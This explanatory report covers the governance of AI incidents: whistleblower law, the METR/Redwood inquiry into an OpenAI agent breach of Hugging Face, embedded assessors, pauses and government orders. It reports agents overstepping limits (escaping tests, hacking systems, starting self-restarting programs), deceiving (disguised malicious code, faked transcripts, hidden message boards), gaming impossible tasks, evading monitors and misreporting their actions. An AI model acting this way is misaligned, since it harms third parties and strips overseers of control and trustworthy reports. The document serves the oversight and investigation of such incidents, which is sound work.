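An employee may be the only person able to tell the authorities about an incident that a company has missed or hidden. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe there is such a violation or danger are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

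Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Executives accused in a report don't receive it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

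These protections have the same weakness as the reporting duty. An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell the attorney general in May about the agents' message board would have needed reason to believe that it created a substantial danger of catastrophe or that OpenAI had broken the law. Failing to report a near miss usually breaks no reporting rule. But a company that fails to follow its own published safety framework violates SB 53, so it would help an employee to check that document before deciding what to disclose and to whom.

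Many people who might notice a problem also fall outside SB 53's protection. A software engineer with no safety duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Staff at an outside testing company such as Irregular may be the first to see a model leave its test environment, but they work for a different employer. Legislators could close this gap by protecting anyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, when they report an event that the developer would have to report.

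## Investigating an incident

The company responsible for an AI incident usually has the model, the logs and the staff who know what happened, so outside investigators can learn little without its help. An investigation has seven steps: preserving records, setting the scope, gaining access, reconstructing events, finding causes, publishing and following up. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI had the final say on most of them. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research describe in detail in their report what they could and could not examine.

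### Preserving the records

Evidence of an AI incident can disappear before any outsider knows there is something to investigate. Staff may let old logs expire, or rebuild a compromised server without copying it first. Agents can also alter records. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that hosted their main message board, which OpenAI copied the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents edited the messages but could not rule it out. Many transcripts also had gaps, often because a test environment had reset and erased an agent's recent activity.

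A developer can limit such losses by copying the logs, the model and the test settings to a separate system as soon as a serious alert arrives, before repairing anything. Victims should keep their own records too. If a victim's logs show actions that are missing from the developer's, the developer's records are incomplete.

### Fixing the scope

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the shared software service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. These dates left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the fact that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

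The investigators and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI requested the other, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate.

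There is a good argument for starting with a narrow inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. But readers may treat the narrow inquiry as a complete one. In a September letter to OpenAI, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, where the agents had communicated for weeks. To guard against this mistake, an agreement can let investigators extend the dates the inquiry covers when the evidence leads outside them.

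### Gaining access

METR has listed the access that outsiders need to find the root cause of an agent's misbehaviour. The investigators in the inquiry at OpenAI had only part of that access.

| Access METR recommends | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that accounted for about 95% |
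| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Staff interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data, for example to see how often similar incidents happened in training | None, because training was outside the scope |
| Retraining experiments, for an even more thorough inquiry | None |

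The missing research model was the most serious gap. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would attack again under slightly different conditions. A developer could instead block ordinary staff from using the model and let investigators run it in an isolated environment.

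OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, and on their third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. From the extra transcripts, they learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, and not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought. If OpenAI had held them to the two days it originally planned, they might have published that error.

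### Reconstructing events

The three investigators were on site for six days, or at most 18 working days in total. To read every transcript, each would have had to read about 72 a day. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes), and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

They therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

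Most of these AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, one of the agents under study had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reviewing it did not clearly call this deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

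Future investigators could reduce this risk by giving the same transcripts to models from different developers and having people read a random sample. Wijk and colleagues checked some of their evidence in ways that others could copy. To estimate what share of the activity their transcripts covered, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They also had to estimate when each action took place, and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

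### Finding the causes

Investigators can easily stop at the first fault a company knows how to fix. OpenAI's repair after the July outage didn't stop its agents from finding another way out. A root-cause inquiry also has to explain why the agents were inclined to look for one.

The METR and Redwood report gives part of the answer. The hacking test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But that doesn't explain why hundreds of them cooperated. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might be the reason. The investigators could not pursue this lead because their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

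METR's proposed retraining experiments could test such an explanation. Researchers would remove the collaboration exercises from the training data, train the model again and see whether its agents still joined a group attack. Retraining a frontier model would be very expensive. A smaller model would be cheaper, but might not behave the same way.

### Publishing and following up

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the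 report. Any company that can redact a report should agree to such a statement, because otherwise readers can't tell whether something important is missing.

Follow-up was the weakest step. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, and the investigators didn't see the company's own report before it came out, so they could not check its claims. An investigation needs someone to return later and test whether the repairs work, because otherwise the first sign that they don't may be another incident.

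### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics argue that OpenAI had too much control for the inquiry to count as independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could redact the report. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any request for information, and complained that it had provided data from only one week. The agreed period was in fact 18 days, although nearly all the transcripts came from the last week.

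The company also decides whom to invite next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also point out that METR took no fee, and that OpenAI answered their questions openly, shared more data on request and brought them in while its own investigation was under way.

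The investigators reached their own conclusions, but within limits that OpenAI set. Any pressure on them was to go easy on the company, so their damaging findings, such as that agents faked parts of their transcripts, are probably more reliable than any reassurance drawn from what the report leaves out.

### The aviation comparison

The NTSB doesn't need a company's permission to investigate an aviation accident. It can issue subpoenas, talk to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena, the lawyers who criticised the reporting laws, want Congress to create a similar body for AI, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the July breach.

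Under their proposal, the body could demand documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and could investigate only that incident. The law would shield some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that companies didn't face duplicate investigations. LawAI reports that Arnold has also called for mandatory incident reporting alongside the power to investigate.

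Aviation investigators' power to demand evidence would transfer well to AI, and would have addressed the worst limits of the OpenAI inquiry. The NTSB's practice of naming a probable cause without assigning blame could transfer too. AI investigators would have one advantage over plane crash investigators, because they can run a model thousands of times under varying conditions.

Other parts of the aviation system have no counterpart in AI:

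- **Visible accidents:** A plane crash is obvious, but a loss of control inside a company may go unnoticed.
- **Protected recorders:** Airliners carry recorders designed to survive a crash. AI developers would first need logs that their agents can't alter.
- **A regulator to act on the findings:** The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days, and the aviation regulator can turn them into binding rules. No federal agency has similar authority over frontier AI.
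- **Time:** The NTSB often takes a year or more to publish its final report. A developer may have replaced the model by then, so an AI board would need to publish early findings within weeks.

Aviation also shows how hard it is to publish evidence while keeping part of it secret. Federal law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio. But after a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, killing 15 people, the board published images that people could use to reconstruct the recording with AI, according to WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. The board then temporarily took down public documents from thousands of investigations. An AI board would have a similar problem with excerpts of a model's reasoning, from which competitors might learn how the developer trained it.

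### State and federal inquiries

Officials investigated the July breach mostly to find out whether OpenAI had broken the law. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve all relevant documents, data and communications. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they also told it to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe.

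A letter like this can't force a company to hand anything over, but it puts the company on notice, and a court may later penalise the company for destroying evidence. The letter reached OpenAI weeks after the breach, too late to save anything the company or its agents had already deleted.

A subpoena is stronger because the recipient must legally respond, though it can challenge the demand in court. Alabama, which had signed the letter, announced one on 24 August as part of an investigation into OpenAI's oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware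 has also served one, a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

These inquiries are separate from a subpoena that 42 attorneys general served on OpenAI in June, before the breach. The subpoena covered advertising, the treatment of children and other consumer issues, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

Senator Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer seven sets of questions. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and for the date OpenAI told its board's safety committee about the breaches. These are good questions for any investigator because they go beyond the dates OpenAI had set for METR and Redwood. But a single senator's letter has no legal force, so OpenAI could decline to answer.

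The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A spokesperson confirmed this on 30 September but gave no details (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). A person with knowledge of the inquiry said the FTC would probably look at harm from rogue AI systems, and planned to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). The FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the inquiry is not simply a response to it. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

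The legal basis is probably the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* suggests the FTC could ask whether a developer unfairly exposed people to a foreseeable cyberattack by failing to contain an agent, or deceived the public about how well its safeguards worked. A company could be cleared on both counts without anyone finding out why its model misbehaved.

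The FTC reportedly also plans to seek testimony from METR's researchers. This makes sense for the FTC, because the researchers know things about the breach that few other outsiders do. But it could make developers less willing to give evaluators access. A law could reduce this problem by protecting evaluators' notes and private conversations while still letting prosecutors demand the underlying logs from the developer.

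### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company under an agreement with it. The assessor could start work on the first day of an incident, already knowing the systems and what normal activity looks like. METR and Redwood's investigators arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, more than two weeks after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement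 learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The terms for Apollo, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are noticeably tighter than those for METR at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
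| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and assessors must involve the company before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publishing | No prior approval | Two reports, but anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
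| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Objecting to redactions | METR may say publicly whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The rules on talking to staff may matter most. An employee who has noticed a problem is unlikely to raise it with an assessor if the company has to join the conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. An outsider who could search staff messages might have told the leaders handling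 the July outage about the agents' message board, which another team had already seen.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and many researchers say the agreements fall short of it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that OpenAI described METR's assignment as less expansive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but anyone can check these criticisms against the published terms. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

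Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR has the highest of three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. At OpenAI, three people could not read the records of a single incident without relying on AI, which supports his argument. One way to check whether a team is large enough is to ask it to list publicly what it had no time to examine.

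According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't send the examiner away. Anthropic requires its assessors to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These rules cover financial ties and leaks, but METR still needs Anthropic's agreement to stay.

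Embedded assessors also need the right to change their plans when something goes wrong. METR can publish assessments of incidents at Anthropic as well as general risks. Apollo's work at OpenAI is organised around four claims, one of which is that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. An incident might relate to one of those claims by chance, but an agreement should explicitly let assessors drop their planned work, see the logs at once and interview the staff on duty.

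## Stopping a model by company decision

A company that says it has "paused" a model may mean anything from ending one task to halting the training of the next model, and much of its other work usually continues. For example, ChatGPT kept running when OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym tests on 19 July 2026.

### What a company can stop

The times below are rough, and assume that staff are on duty and know the procedure.

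| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session or task | An automated monitor, the user or on-call staff | Seconds to minutes | All other sessions, and any program the agent has started elsewhere |
| One feature, such as web access | The product or security team | Minutes to hours | The model's other uses |
| The newest version, when the company restores an earlier one | The product team | Hours, if the earlier version is still available | The earlier version, with its own faults |
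| All public access | Senior executives or the board | Hours | Internal use, training and any copies outside the company |
| Internal deployment | Heads of research or security | Minutes for one system, days to find every use | Public products and, unless the company halts it too, training |
| A training run | Staff in charge of the run, or executives | Minutes | Other runs, existing models and the saved copy of the halted one |

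OpenAI already lets software decide when to halt a single task, the narrowest kind of stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that halts a task when the model's reasoning or actions look unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then review the action and let the task continue, but a task started by another company's software just stops. OpenAI admits that false alarms will interrupt some legitimate work.

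Ending a session doesn't undo what an agent has set up on other computers. In July, agents gained a foothold in an application hosted by Modal and ran programs on Hugging Face's servers that one agent called a fleet that could restart itself. Shutting down the agents at OpenAI would not have removed those programs. Responders also have to cancel stolen credentials and ask every affected company to search for anything the agents left behind.

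A company can be slow to stop internal deployment because it must first find every place where staff use the model. After the breach, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each remaining project separately.

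OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove the delay of up to an hour that its current rules allow. A false alarm that stops a test does little harm, because staff can restart the test, but one that cuts off a public model can do serious harm if a hospital relies on it. A developer could therefore automate stops for tests and training first, and leave people to decide whether to end public access.

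### Copies that nobody can recall

A company can shut down a model completely only if it controls every copy. Anyone who has downloaded open weights can run them on their own computers and alter them, for example to remove safeguards. The developer can take down the official download, but existing copies will still work and their owners can pass them on, so the last reliable chance to stop such a model is before release. When OpenAI delayed an open-weights model in July 2025, Sam Altman wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

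The same is true of stolen weights, except that the developer may not know a copy exists. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A model might also copy its own weights. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that the July agents did this but points out that public evidence can't rule it out, because they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. When a company announces that it has shut down a dangerous model, it should also say whether it has looked for copies.

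### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer because of the breach and because of Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

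| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | The breach | In stages, after individual checks |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | The breach | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Higher safety and security standards for training | 28 August |
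| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra's hacking ability | As each project met the rules |
| Some small experimental training runs | Higher safety and security standards for training | Still on hold on 1 September |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Forlini calls it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. No law required the pause. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required companies to maintain a "kill switch", but SB 53 left that requirement out, according to Mission Local (2026).

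OpenAI's conditions for restarting were vague. On 18 August, it said it would use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest run. That run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI says the new requirements were in place by then, but its posts include no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

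OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the August announcement. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

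The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of its target. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's new safeguards rely heavily on those monitors, so the case for release depends more on Astra's good behaviour in tests.

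OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model misreported its own actions to users more often than its predecessor and sometimes started tasks without permission, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard. OpenAI still planned to train further models from the same base.

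### Promises to pause

Several developers promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards a model would need after crossing each one. Staff were to test models as they improved. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. This design is attractive because a company chooses its limits before it has a valuable product to lose.

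The tests may not give a clear answer. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. One response, which OpenAI chose with Astra, is to act when the company can't rule out the danger instead of waiting for proof.

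Thresholds also give a company a reason not to admit crossing one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's old policy had this flaw because reaching a higher level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do. It gave three main reasons: its ambiguous test results had made the public case for action weak, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. The first reason helps explain why thresholds failed to persuade governments and rivals. It is a weaker explanation of why Anthropic couldn't keep its own promise, since Anthropic says it adopted the stricter safeguards anyway when its tests were unclear.

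Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps two conditional promises to delay development. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, and the other if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained catastrophic risk. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation that worries Anthropic most. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

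The old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They also note that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had not corrected the impression that the promise was binding.

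The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's own documents confirm the finding about Anthropic. A weakened pledge can still have some effect. A month after the report was published, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, citing its safety policy.

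### The competition argument

Anthropic's central argument is that a careful company that stops alone could make the world less safe. Its rivals would continue, the least careful of them would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Even if two developers would both prefer that both slow down, neither will do so if each expects the other to carry on, because a developer that slows down alone loses customers and influence while the danger remains. US companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead.

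But careless developers can make this argument too. It supports continuing only if the company is safer than its rivals, and a company is a poor judge of that. The argument is also stronger for some dangers than others. If a rival will soon sell a model that helps people make weapons, withholding a similar one may achieve little. But if a company's own agents are breaking into other companies' systems, stopping them prevents that harm whatever its rivals do.

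How much a company loses by stopping also depends on how long it stops. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold for longer, then released its most capable model in early September. This is some evidence that a company can make a short, partial pause without losing its competitive position, despite the expense and delay, but it offers little evidence about a year-long pause.

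Williams and Freund agree that the competition problem is real, but argue that a pause could help solve it. A company that gives up revenue sends a more convincing warning than one that publishes a worrying report but releases the model anyway, and governments might respond. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, and that it could still have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

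### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not call for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the letter attracted signatures partly because it separated preparation from an immediate slowdown and avoided the word "pause".

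In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) that day copied a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached nearly 1,400. Support went well beyond dissatisfied junior staff. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

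OpenAI welcomed the letter. The day after publication, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development. In August, OpenAI described its own pause as "pacing model development", and Pachocki called for tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, less than four months after dropping its promise to pause alone. Some investors dismissed talk of a slowdown as the leading companies' attempt to write rules that would protect them from competitors.

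Even a chief executive's signature on the letter doesn't commit the company to anything. The letter says that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone, so a company can support it and keep its plans unchanged until governments act.

### Signs that a pause is real

A credible announcement lists the models, training runs and uses that have stopped, with dates, and what continues. OpenAI disclosed more than most companies would have to, but said only that "a significant number" of Astra projects remained paused, which could mean a small part of the work or nearly all of it. A company should also say how it is using the freed computing power, because it could speed up another training run.

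Outside confirmation of a pause is just as important. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. The official's confirmation shows that OpenAI gave notice, but not that any work stopped. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research covered nothing after 13 July, so it couldn't check the pause either. An embedded assessor could check it by comparing the company's statement with its records of which jobs ran on which computers.

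Finally, the company should publish its conditions for restarting the model before it runs the tests, and say who will decide whether the model has met them. If it chooses the pass mark after seeing the results, it can set one that the model has already met. OpenAI's test for attacks on surrounding security systems would have made a good condition if OpenAI had announced in advance how many attempts it would tolerate.

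## Stopping a model by government order

No US federal law expressly lets an official halt an AI model because it is dangerous. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order limits on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The European Commission can restrict or recall some models under the EU AI Act, and national regulators have blocked AI services under privacy law. Members of Congress have proposed wider emergency powers, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

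### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm that Friday it received a government order barring any foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

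The order did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

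Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One law lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

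Both grounds were doubtful. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

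The Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also rejects harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on releases of future models, which the order did not cover.

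The episode shows that the government can use a trade power to take a public model offline within hours. But export law controls who may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model at home. If Commerce had sent OpenAI the same order in early July, the order would have kept some foreign employees away from the models but would not have stopped the agents. Anthropic also had no stated standard to meet, because the order gave no specific reason. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

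### White House limits on OpenAI's models

The White House got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The next day OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but could not share how the government decided (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

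OpenAI described the limits as voluntary (Fortune, 2026) and planned a general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026). A White House official disputed that the government had "cleared" the model, saying OpenAI had never needed permission (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI may not have needed permission legally, but it had just seen Commerce force a rival to withdraw its newest models. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court.

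These limits covered only who could buy the model, so they gave the government no control over how OpenAI used it internally. While officials were checking customers, OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol in the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach in July. Agents broke into Hugging Face two days after the planned release date.

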